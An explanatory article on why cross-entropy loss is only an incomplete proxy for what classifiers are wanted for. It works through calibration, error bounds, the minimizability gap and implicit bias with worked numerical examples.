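# Cross-entropy loss as an incomplete objective for classifiers

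## How a classifier is trained and what it is wanted for

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Cross-entropy loss measures how far a classifier's probabilities fall short of the correct answers. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting examples whose classes people know, then adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the average cross-entropy over those examples is low. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a lecture note for graduate students, calls the loss "more or less de facto standard" for training neural networks.

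People deploy classifiers to solve practical problems, not to minimise cross-entropy. A hospital wants a program that misses few tumours and signals uncertainty about scans that need a second look. A mail provider wants to stop spam even when the senders have studied its filter. The usual training procedure uses a series of proxies for these goals, each easier to measure or minimise than the one before, and each can be a poor substitute for a different reason.

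### From an input to a loss

Write x for an input and y for its label, the correct class. The training set is a list of n such pairs. For every input a neural network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and the classifier decides for the class with the highest logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Other functions could also produce positive numbers that sum to one. Cho justifies choosing softmax by a principle of caution. Of all the ways to spread probability over the classes, softmax gives the one that maximises the expected logit plus the entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread.

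The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Over the training set it is the average:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

If the first of the three classes above is correct, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. The loss is zero when the correct class has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Cross-entropy loss is also called log loss or negative log-likelihood and, when there are two classes, logistic loss.

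Putting softmax inside the logarithm gives a form that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, use for their theoretical analysis. The loss on an example with correct class k equals

log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ)), with the sum over all rivals j ≠ k.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, or logits. The score margin of an example is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is 1 in the example above, and it is negative whenever the decision is wrong.

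Gradient descent then trains the model. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, usually estimating it from a small random batch of examples. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pⱼ for each incorrect class, so here the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. A step therefore pushes the correct logit up and the others down, with the strongest downward push on the incorrect class that currently has the highest probability.

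### Why training does not minimise errors directly

The obvious alternative to cross-entropy is to count mistakes. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Gradient descent cannot use this loss because it stays flat until the scores of the correct class and its rival cross, where it jumps. If a small change of parameters shrinks the correct class's deficit from 1.00 to 0.99, the classifier has improved slightly, but the loss is still 1. Cho writes that this leaves "almost no signal" about how to change the parameters, and Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026) note in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, decreases smoothly as predictions approach the right answer. It is a surrogate loss, which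 developers minimise in place of the loss that matters because it is easier to minimise.

The step itself can be partly smoothed. Gomez and colleagues take the scores that a batch of inputs receives for a class and project them onto the set of vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the expected number of members of that class. They then apply a squared error to the result. A temperature setting controls how sharp the projection is. Near zero, the projection approaches the hard choice and the gradients become useless again, so any workable setting gives another surrogate, though perhaps a closer one.

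The second obstacle is that searching for parameter settings that make few mistakes can be intractable, even for linear rules, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. They considered sets of examples on which a very simple rule, of the form "this feature and that one and not a third", is right 99 per cent of the time. A linear rule can express any rule of that form, but finding a linear rule that is right on even 51 per cent of the examples is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. A rule that always gives the more common answer is already right on at least 50 per cent.

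The theorem concerns the worst case and applies only to algorithms that must output a linear rule. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that no NP-hardness result was known for algorithms free to output any classifier, and that the evidence of hardness for them rested on cryptographic and average-case assumptions. When some linear rule fits every example perfectly, finding one is easy. So the hardness results do not rule out fitting a particular network to make the fewest errors on a particular set of photographs, and the flat gradient is the more immediate obstacle. Using a surrogate loss does not remove the hardness either. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) cites an earlier result that linear rules found through convex surrogates (bowl-shaped losses, such as cross-entropy for a linear rule) can have an error rate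 arbitrarily many times that of the best rule.

### Calibration and the robustness margin

An error rate measures only a classifier's decisions. Users who act on the stated probabilities also need calibration, which means that about 80 per cent of the cases given a probability of 0.8 should belong to the class in question. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constant classifier to illustrate that calibration and accuracy are separate. If 30 per cent of emails are spam, a filter that outputs 0.30 for every email is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling spam from other email.

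With many classes, researchers usually check only the confidence, which is the probability of the chosen class. They sort test items into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. This average is called the expected calibration error. A common way to correct bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number T. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes choosing T to make the held-out labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy over T. Dividing by T keeps the logits in the same order, so it changes the loss without changing any decisions.

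Some users also need decisions that survive small disturbances of the input. The robustness margin is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the decision. It is easy to confuse with the score margin, because both describe a distance from a tie, but one is a length in the space of inputs and the other a difference between outputs. For a linear classifier with two classes the relation is exact:

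robustness margin = |score margin| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two classes and the double bars denote a measure of length matched to the way one measures changes to the input. Doubling all weights and offsets doubles every score margin and leaves every robustness margin where it was. Deep networks have no such formula, and computing their robustness margin exactly is intractable; a search for the nearest input with a different decision gives an upper bound. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared such estimates with the lead of the top logit over the runner-up. In most of the networks they examined, all of which other researchers or they themselves had trained specially for robustness, the two quantities ranked test images in a similar order, with correlations of up to 0.86. In two networks the relation was markedly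 weaker. A large score margin can thus be a useful sign of a large robustness margin in networks of this special kind, though nothing in its definition makes it one.

### The chain of substitutions

What a user wants and what a training run delivers are six quantities apart, counting both ends:

1. the user's expected cost over the inputs met in use, including any that an opponent chooses;
2. the error rate on those inputs;
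3. the error rate on the training distribution, the source from which the training examples came;
4. the expected cross-entropy on the training distribution;
5. the average cross-entropy on the finite training set;
6. the particular solution at which gradient descent arrives.

A metric can fail to reflect what a classifier is wanted for. Error rate, for example, treats all mistakes as equally bad, even when some do more harm than others. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a program that always answers "healthy" has an error rate of 1 per cent but misses every tumour. According to course notes from the University of Cambridge, users can invent any loss that is useful for judging predictions on held-out data. The choice is more restricted in training, because gradient descent requires a differentiable loss.

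Once a classifier is in use, its inputs come from the deployment distribution instead of the training distribution. A new hospital, for example, has different scanners and different patients. Learning theory mostly assumes that the two distributions are the same. Cho starts from this assumption but remarks that it is "certainly not true in reality". An adversary who studies the classifier before choosing inputs makes the mismatch worse, sometimes with changes too slight for a person to notice.

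Mao and colleagues give exact conditions under which a classifier whose expected cross-entropy is close enough to its minimum must also have an error rate close to the minimum error rate. Far from the minimum cross-entropy, a classifier with lower expected cross-entropy than another can have a higher error rate.

Using a sample average in place of an expected value introduces chance error. Cho derives a standard bound on this error for a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate exceeds its rate on n examples by less than √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent certainty, that is 1.4 percentage points. Training, however, selects a classifier from the hypothesis set, all the functions the model could represent, because it does well on those same examples. For a choice among K candidates, the same argument gives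 √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n). A toy network with a million parameters, each restricted to two values, has 2 to the power of a million candidates. The bound is then 5.9, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Real networks often do far better than this bound suggests, but counting candidates does not explain why. The argument also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to cross-entropy. A plot in Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* shows the simplest consequence of sampling, which is that the sample average and the expected loss reach their lowest points at different parameter values.

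Even the average loss on the training set does not fully determine which classifier training produces. A large network may have many parameter settings that fit the training set equally well but treat new inputs differently. The initial parameters, the random batches and the step size all influence which of these settings training reaches. Researchers call a systematic tendency towards one kind of solution implicit bias. Developers also influence the result when they save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

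### Four test items

A small example shows how cross-entropy relates to errors. Two classifiers sort the same four test items into two classes, using a decision threshold of one half.

| Classifier | Probability given to the true class | Mean cross-entropy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 0.237 | 1 |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.511 | 0 |

A has less than half the loss of B, yet only A makes a mistake. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains that cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the true class has probability 1, while the error rate reaches its minimum once the true class has the highest probability. Raising an item from 0.60 to 0.99 lowers its loss by 0.50 and changes no decision. Three such reductions more than offset A's fourth item, where its loss is 0.41 higher than B's. A would still have the lower loss and the higher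 error rate with any fourth probability between about 0.134 and one half. Below 0.134, A would be worse on both measures.

Temperature scaling can reverse the ranking of A and B. Setting T = 0.1 multiplies all logits by ten, which lowers B's loss to 0.017 and raises A's to 1.018 without changing any of their decisions. The original comparison therefore partly measured the scale of the logits.

Whether A or B is the better classifier depends on how it will be used. If the user sends every item with a confidence below 0.70 to a human expert, A classifies three items, all correctly, and the expert gets the one it would have got wrong. With B, the expert gets all four. A user who must accept every automatic decision should prefer B on this evidence, although four items are very few.

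The same divergence occurs in full-scale networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) tracked a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, cross-entropy on the test images rose while, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent. A developer who kept the version with the lowest test cross-entropy would have passed over a later, more accurate one.

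## When low cross-entropy guarantees few errors

Classifier A in the four-item example had a lower loss than classifier B and made more mistakes, so comparing two losses does not settle which classifier errs less. A single loss can still put a ceiling on the error rate. When a classifier decides wrongly, some incorrect class has at least as high a probability as the correct one. The correct class then has at most one half, and the example costs at least −log 0.5, or 0.693. For any classifier and any set of examples, therefore,

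error rate ≤ average cross-entropy / 0.693

A's loss of 0.237 implies an error rate of at most 34 per cent, and its actual rate was 25 per cent. A spam filter with an average loss of 0.02 on a batch of emails has misclassified at most 2.9 per cent of them.

The ceiling on the error rate is useful only when the loss can get close to zero, which is often impossible. Suppose that 60 per cent of all emails with a certain text are spam and the recipient asked for the rest. Any filter that sees only the text has an expected loss of at least 0.673 on these emails, so the ceiling is at least 97 per cent, although the best filter errs on only 40 per cent. Theorists therefore use the excess cross-entropy, which is the expected cross-entropy minus the lowest value that any function could reach. Similarly, the excess error is the error rate minus the lowest possible error rate, which is that of the Bayes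 classifier, the rule that picks the most probable class for each input.

### The minimiser over all functions

The case for cross-entropy is strongest when the model can represent every function. Fix one input x and write ηₖ for the true probability of class k given x. If the model gives the classes probabilities pₖ, its expected loss at x is

−Σ ηₖ log pₖ = −Σ ηₖ log ηₖ + Σ ηₖ log(ηₖ / pₖ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels at x, which no model can change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 gives Σ ηₖ log(pₖ/ηₖ) ≤ Σ (pₖ − ηₖ) ≤ 0, with equality only when every pₖ equals ηₖ. The expected loss at x is therefore lowest when the model gives the true conditional probabilities. A model that can represent any function can match them at each input separately, and its highest-scoring class is then the Bayes choice everywhere.

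If an input belongs to the first of two classes 70 per cent of the time, assigning that class a probability of 0.7 gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.611. Assigning 0.5 gives 0.693 and assigning 0.9 gives 0.765, so both underconfidence and overconfidence raise the loss. The ideal minimiser of cross-entropy is also perfectly calibrated, whereas minimising errors alone does not require calibration.

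Real training stops short of the exact minimum, so theorists study what happens to the error as the loss approaches it. A surrogate loss is consistent if, on every distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose excess surrogate loss goes to zero also has excess error that goes to zero. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) credits Tong Zhang (2004) and Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe (2006) with studying this property for a broad family of convex losses. Bartlett and his co-authors found a simple test for two-class losses that depend on the score margin. As *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) restates it, a convex loss is consistent exactly when its slope at margin zero exists and is negative. Cross-entropy passes, with a slope of −1/2 there. Most other common losses pass too,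 so consistency is a minimum requirement and gives no reason to prefer cross-entropy.

### How many errors a small excess allows

Consistency describes a limit, while a developer has one model with some remaining excess. For two classes, a bound follows in a few steps. Take an input whose more probable class has true probability η. A classifier that picks the other class errs there with probability η instead of 1 − η, an excess error of 2η − 1. To pick it, the classifier must give the more probable class at most one half, and of all those values one half itself costs least. The excess cross-entropy at this input is then at least 0.693 minus the entropy of the labels, and that difference is never smaller than (2η − 1)²/2. Averaging over all inputs preserves the relation, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The result is

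excess error ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy)

Mao and colleagues prove the inequality for any number of classes. An excess loss of 0.02 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms) allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error. To guarantee at most one percentage point, the excess loss must be at most 0.00005 nats.

A better proof could not reduce the allowance of 20 points by much. If every email resembles the ambiguous one above, with a 60 per cent chance of being spam, a filter that always states a spam probability just under one half labels every email legitimate. It errs on 60 per cent of them, against 40 per cent for the Bayes classifier. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats, against a minimum of 0.673, so an excess loss of 0.020 nats produces an excess error of 20 percentage points, almost exactly what the bound permits.

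This example works only if the two classes are almost equally likely at every input. If the more probable class instead has a true probability of at least 0.9 at every input, each wrong choice adds at least 0.368 nats of excess loss for every 0.8 of excess error. An excess loss of 0.02 nats then limits the excess error rate to at most 4.3 percentage points. Cross-entropy is therefore a much better guide to errors on photographs of obvious cats and dogs than on borderline medical scans.

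Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) show in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that the smooth losses in common use, including cross-entropy, all have bounds that grow as the square root of the excess loss when that excess is near zero. The bounds grow in proportion to the excess loss for piecewise-linear losses, such as the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. However, piecewise-linear losses are harder to minimise in deep networks.

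The converse of the bound also fails, because a classifier with no excess error can still have high excess cross-entropy. For example, a filter that outputs 0.999 for every one of the ambiguous emails makes the Bayes decision each time, so it has no excess error, but its excess cross-entropy is 2.09 nats.

### A model with one weight

The derivation assumed that the model's probabilities could be set separately at each input. A real model has a fixed form, and changing a parameter to improve its output on one input changes its output on others. Mao and colleagues note in their 2024 analysis that consistency provides no information about a hypothesis set smaller than the set of all functions, which is the kind that developers use. One traditional reply is that developers can use richer models as their data grow and so approach the unrestricted case. Ben-David and colleagues answer that, without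 strong additional assumptions, such arguments typically establish only what happens in the limit.

A tiny model shows how large the damage can be. It has one input x and one weight w, gives the positive class the score wx, and decides for the positive class when the score is above zero. The data consist of three positive examples at x = 1 and one negative example at x = 10. The average cross-entropy is

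[3 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(10w))] / 4

Any positive w classifies the three positive examples correctly and the negative one wrongly. Any negative w does the reverse.

| Weight w | Mean cross-entropy | Errors out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.985 | 3 |
| −0.164 | 0.628 (minimum) | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.812 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.735 | 1 |

Minimising the loss puts the weight near w = −0.164, where the classifier gets three of the four examples wrong. Any positive weight would give only one error, but its loss would be above 0.693, the value at w = 0. The loss has a single minimum and no noise, so neither a poor optimiser nor a small sample explains the result.

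The cause is the size of the one negative input. Each example's contribution to the slope of the loss is the error in its predicted probability multiplied by x. At w = 0 all probabilities are one half, so the three positive examples together push the weight up with a strength of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the negative example pushes it down with a strength of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The weight therefore becomes negative and settles at w = −0.164, where the two strengths are equal. There, each positive example has a probability of 0.459 for its true class, and the three errors of 0.541 add up to 1.62. The negative example has a probability of 0.838 for its true class, and ten times its error of 0.162 is also 1.62.

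The zero-one loss is 1 for any mistake, however far the score lies on the wrong side. Cross-entropy is roughly the size of the wrong score, so at w = 1 the negative example alone contributes 10 nats. If the negative example were at x = 2, it would push with a strength of only 1 at the start, and the minimiser would be positive and make one mistake. The minimiser changes sign when the negative example is at x = 3.

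Adding a second parameter removes the problem. With the score wx + b, the choice w = −1 and b = 5 classifies all four examples correctly at a loss of 0.015, and scaling both parameters up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The loss function and the data have not changed, so the failure came from using cross-entropy with a hypothesis set that could not fit both groups at once.

### The minimizability gap

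Mao and colleagues give bounds that take the hypothesis set into account. Write H for the set, E(h) for the error rate of a function h in it and C(h) for its expected cross-entropy, and let E\* and C\* be the lowest values that functions in H can reach. The price of having to serve all inputs with one function is what they call the minimizability gap:

M = (lowest expected loss of one function in H) − (expected loss if each input could have its own best function from H)

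The gap is never negative, and every loss has its own. In the one-weight example, a very large positive weight brings the loss at x = 1 as close to zero as one likes, and a very large negative weight does the same at x = 10. With a separate weight for each input the loss would vanish, so the cross-entropy gap is the full 0.628. The gap for the zero-one loss is 0.25, because the best single weight still makes one mistake in four. With M_C and M_E for the two gaps, the bound reads

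E(h) − E\* + M_E ≤ √(2 × (C(h) − C\* + M_C))

The bound holds for hypothesis sets that treat the classes alike and can produce any score at any given input. When both gaps are zero, it reduces to the simple square-root bound.

As training approaches the best function in the set, C(h) − C\* goes to zero but the gaps do not change. With a cross-entropy gap of 0.02, even a perfect minimiser may have an error rate above the best in the set by as much as 20 percentage points minus the zero-one gap. In the one-weight example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 1.12, so the inequality is true but does not limit the error rate. The simple ceiling from the start of this section is slightly lower there, at 0.91, but no more useful. The 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues makes the general point that reducing the surrogate loss to its best value in the set cannot guarantee that the error rate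 also reaches its best value in the set.

A consistent loss can even do worse than an inconsistent one. The same paper cites a 2013 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that, in some cases, minimising a consistent loss leaves a constant error rate, while minimising an inconsistent one brings it towards zero.

The cross-entropy gap is zero when the hypothesis set contains the function that gives the true conditional probabilities. It is small when some function in the set comes close to the lowest possible loss at nearly every input. If each input has only one possible class, that function must give the class a probability near 1 throughout its region and change steeply at the border. Mao and colleagues consider the case where the set contains a perfect classifier particularly relevant to complex neural networks. That is plausible for large networks on clearly labelled photographs, but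 the gap depends on the whole distribution, so a perfect fit to the training examples does not show that the gap is small.

A developer whose loss stays at 0.65 cannot tell whether the problem resembles the ambiguous emails, where the minimum loss is 0.673, or the one-weight example, where it is 0.628. Minimising cross-entropy gives the best possible decisions for the emails, but the one-weight model makes three times as many errors as necessary. To distinguish the two cases, the developer would have to know how much of the loss comes from real uncertainty in the labels. A low loss settles the question, since the gap cannot exceed the lowest loss in the set, but in that case dividing the loss by 0.693 already limits the error rate, and the gap is not needed.

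How much the newer bound adds to the older one depends on the scores a model can produce. If every score is possible at every input, the cross-entropy gap equals the approximation error, which is the difference in loss between the best function in the set and the best function of all. The new bound is then the old one with its terms rearranged. The two bounds differ when the scores are limited. With ten classes and logits between −2 and 2, the probability of the correct class is at most 0.858, so the loss is at least 0.153 nats even when the label is certain. The approximation error includes this minimum loss, but the gap does not. Zhong extends the theory to such bounded sets, which are closer to the networks people train.

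### How badly a linear rule can do

Ben-David and colleagues give a construction showing that the failure in the one-weight example can occur even when the model has an offset. A version with 100 examples has 45 positive ones at x = 0.1, 45 negative ones at x = −0.1, and ten outliers with the opposite pattern: five positive ones at −1 and five negative ones at +1. Predicting "positive" whenever x > 0 makes ten mistakes. The data are symmetric, so the best offset for cross-entropy is zero. At w = 0, the ten outliers contribute +5 to the gradient of the summed loss and the other 90 examples contribute −4.5, so the minimiser has a negative weight and misclassifies all 90.

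The same thing can happen with any share of outliers, however small, if the majority is close enough to zero. Ben-David and colleagues' proof covers every convex loss, so replacing cross-entropy with the hinge loss does not prevent it.

An error guarantee is possible when the data meet a certain condition. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that some linear rule classifies all but a share ν of them correctly and at a distance of at least M from its boundary. Ben-David and colleagues show that minimising the hinge loss (over rules whose weights satisfy the corresponding limit) then gives an error rate below ν(1/M + 1), and that no convex loss can guarantee a rate below half of that. With ν = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the hinge loss guarantees at most 11 per cent errors, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 5.5 per cent. For small M, their lower limit on the error rate that cross-entropy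 can guarantee grows about as fast as the limit for the hinge loss. For the exponential loss, which is e to the power of the score in favour of the wrong class, the limit grows exponentially in 1/M.

These data sets are contrived, and cross-entropy does better on more natural ones. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs that stay within a bounded region, spread equally in all directions and do not pile up anywhere. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on cross-entropy reaches an error rate of order √OPT on such inputs, where OPT is the error rate of the best linear rule through the origin. The paper constructs a distribution of this kind on which even the exact minimiser of cross-entropy does no better than order √OPT, because a small patch of mislabelled points and a lopsided strip along the border together tilt the decision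 line.

The theorem guarantees that the minimiser's error rate is at least √OPT/(60π), or about √OPT/188. This bound exceeds OPT only when the best rule makes fewer than about three mistakes in 100,000. If the best rule makes one mistake per million, the minimiser must make at least five per million. The theorem establishes the growth rate but does not show that cross-entropy fails badly at ordinary error rates.

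The distribution's density also jumps at its edges. Ji and colleagues prove that if the density instead changes gradually with direction, the cross-entropy minimiser has an error rate within a constant factor of OPT for bounded inputs. For unbounded inputs whose large values are exponentially rare, the bound gains a further factor of log(1/OPT). The condition on large values is consistent with the one-weight example, where a single distant input caused the failure. When the density does jump, training again with a hinge-type loss, starting from the cross-entropy solution, reduces the error rate to about OPT, again up to a logarithmic factor.

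### The same distribution and a successful search

All the bounds on excess error compare loss and error rate on the same distribution. If 5 per cent of a hospital's scans come from a machine not represented in the training distribution, the classifier can get all of them wrong, adding five percentage points to the overall error rate however low the expected training loss was. An adversary who chooses the inputs can concentrate on the region where the classifier fails, and guarantees for inputs that an adversary can alter require a different notion of consistency.

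The theory also concerns expected cross-entropy, which nobody observes, so Mao and colleagues derive a version for a function that minimises the average loss over m training examples from the same distribution. This version adds two terms under the square root, one for the variety of functions in the set and one for chance. The chance term is 2B√(log(2/δ)/(2m)), where B is the largest possible loss on an example and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples, B = 5 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.061. Even with no gap and no penalty for variety, the bound then allows 35 percentage points of excess error. If the functions in the set can produce any score, cross-entropy has no finite B, so the numerical guarantee needs the extension to bounded scores. For one finished model, a held-out test set gives a much more precise estimate of the error rate.

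Finally, training has to find the minimum. With a linear score, cross-entropy is convex, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches its lowest value. There is no such general guarantee for deep networks, and because C\* is unknown, a developer cannot tell how far a trained network's expected loss is from it. Large networks often reach near-zero loss on the training examples, but this does not show that their expected loss is near its lowest value.

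## What the loss rewards once every training example is right

A large network often classifies every training example correctly well before its training ends. Its error rate on the training set cannot fall any further, but its cross-entropy can, so gradient descent goes on changing the parameters. The reason lies in the slope of the loss. For an example with correct class k, the loss in terms of the logits is

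L = −zₖ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

With respect to a logit zⱼ, the first term has a slope of −1 if j is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The slope of the second term is exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which is the softmax probability pⱼ. Together they give the slopes stated earlier, in one formula:

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where y is the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The slopes would vanish only if the correct class had a probability of exactly 1. With finite logits softmax gives every class a positive probability, so this never happens, unless a computer rounds a tiny number to zero.

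With two classes, the loss at score margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. At these margins, the slope with respect to m is almost the same size as the loss, so training slows but does not stop.

### Larger weights without new decisions

Suppose a linear classifier has no offset and its training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear rule gets every example right. Doubling the weights of such a rule moves an example at score margin 5 to margin 10 and reduces its loss by a factor of about 148, but changes no decision or robustness margin.

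The training loss therefore has no minimum at any finite weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this by showing that, at any setting of the weights, adding a small multiple of a separating rule's weights raises every score margin and so lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss towards zero and the length of the weights towards infinity.

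Only the direction of the weights affects the decisions. Many directions may separate the data, and the loss can approach zero along each of them. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent nevertheless approaches one particular direction, the maximum-margin separator, which is the rule whose distance to the nearest training example is greatest. Write ŵ for the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its own class. After t steps the weights are

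w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t.

This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like e^(−margin) when its margin is large. For inputs of similar size, an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. The examples closest to the boundary therefore come to determine almost the whole update, and those same examples determine the maximum-margin separator.

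Two training examples illustrate the process, a positive one at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −2). The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any two positive weights classify both correctly. The examples lie at distances w₁/‖w‖ and 2w₂/‖w‖ from the decision line. The maximum-margin separator makes these distances equal, so it has w₂/w₁ = 0.5. Replacing cross-entropy with e^(−margin), which is very close to it at large margins, makes the problem solvable by hand. Gradient descent from zero with tiny steps then gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t), where t is now the number of steps times the step size.

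| t | Summed loss | w₂/w₁ | Distance of the nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.600 | 0.857 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.550 | 0.876 |
| limit | 0 | 0.500 | 0.894 |

Between the second and third rows, the loss falls a thousandfold, while the gap between the ratio of the weights and 0.5 only halves. Soudry and colleagues prove that the same rates hold in general, with the loss falling as 1/t and, for almost all data sets, the direction of the weights approaching its limit only as 1/log t.

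For a linear classifier, the slope that never vanishes is useful because it keeps moving the classifier towards the maximum-margin separator, which has the largest possible robustness margin on its worst training example, measured by Euclidean distance. A classifier with a large margin on the training examples may still rely on a shortcut. Soudry and colleagues suggest that the slow improvement in direction helps explain why developers benefit from continuing to train after the last training error is gone. However, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey by Vardi (2022), cites a result by Ohad Shamir that far shorter training already achieves a sufficient margin on enough of the examples to generalise well.

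The result also depends on the algorithm. Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, has a different bias, and changing one weight at a time leads to a separator that is optimal for another measure of distance. Losses that fall more slowly than exponentially at large margins can also change the limit.

### From linear rules to networks

The loss similarly rewards larger parameters in many networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by α multiplies its output by α^L, for some fixed L. A plain three-layer network without offsets, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, has L = 3. Scaling up all its parameters by 10 per cent scales up all its scores by about 33 per cent.

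Vardi credits the main theorem on such networks to Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and to Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky. The theorem applies to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss ever becomes small enough, the loss then converges to zero and the parameters converge in direction. The limit is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of the problem of finding the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Such a point meets certain conditions that every solution must meet, but it may not be even a local optimum.

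The conclusion is also weaker than the linear one because it compares scores with the length of the parameter vector, which in a deep network limits the robustness margin only loosely. In 2022 Vardi described the bias of non-homogeneous networks as "not well-understood". These networks include ResNets, which are widely used for images and have connections that skip layers. The theorems also describe training that never stops, but when training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, the starting parameters of some simple networks still influence which solution it reaches.

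### When accuracy improves and test loss rises

Larger weights also increase the scores that produce wrong decisions. The loss on a misclassified test example is roughly the size of its wrong score, so it grows in proportion to the weights, while the loss on correctly classified examples is already near zero. Test loss can therefore rise while changes in the direction of the weights are still improving accuracy. Two classifiers tested on the same 100 two-class items show how large the effect can be.

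| Classifier | Items right | Probability of the true class when right | Probability of the true class when wrong | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.215 |
| D | 92 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.554 |

D makes two fewer mistakes than C but has more than twice its loss. Each of D's eight mistakes contributes a loss of 6.91, and together they account for 99.8 per cent of its total.

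D's probabilities are consistent with the earlier result that the ideal minimiser of cross-entropy gives the true probabilities, because that result concerns the expected loss, whereas a training set usually contains each input once, with one label. Suppose 60 per cent of a certain kind of email is spam but every email is worded differently. A sufficiently flexible model can then give each training email's recorded label a probability near 1, which minimises the average loss on the training set but is wrong as a forecast for the next email. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists overfitting among the suspected causes of overconfidence. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues in which having too many parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence.

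### Measuring and correcting confidence

A classifier is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its average confidence is lower. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average size of this gap over the confidence bins. D has a confidence of 0.999 on all 100 items and gets 92 right, so its ECE is 0.079.

The ECE of C depends on the bins. C's confidence is 0.9 on the 90 items it gets right and 0.7 on the ten it gets wrong. In a single bin, its average confidence of 0.88 is close to its accuracy of 0.90, and the ECE is 0.02. With separate bins for the two confidence levels, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. Underconfidence and overconfidence cancel within a wide bin, so C is better calibrated than D when measured with one bin and worse when measured with two. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* reports an earlier finding that binning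 tends to make ECE too low. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the one-hot label.

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T, brings the probabilities closer together when T is above 1 and pushes them further apart when T is below 1. For D, the best value is T = 2.83, which lowers every confidence from 0.999 to 0.92, the ECE to zero and the cross-entropy to 0.279. If the model gets every training example right, those examples can't be used to choose T, because lowering T keeps reducing the loss, for the same reason that larger weights do.

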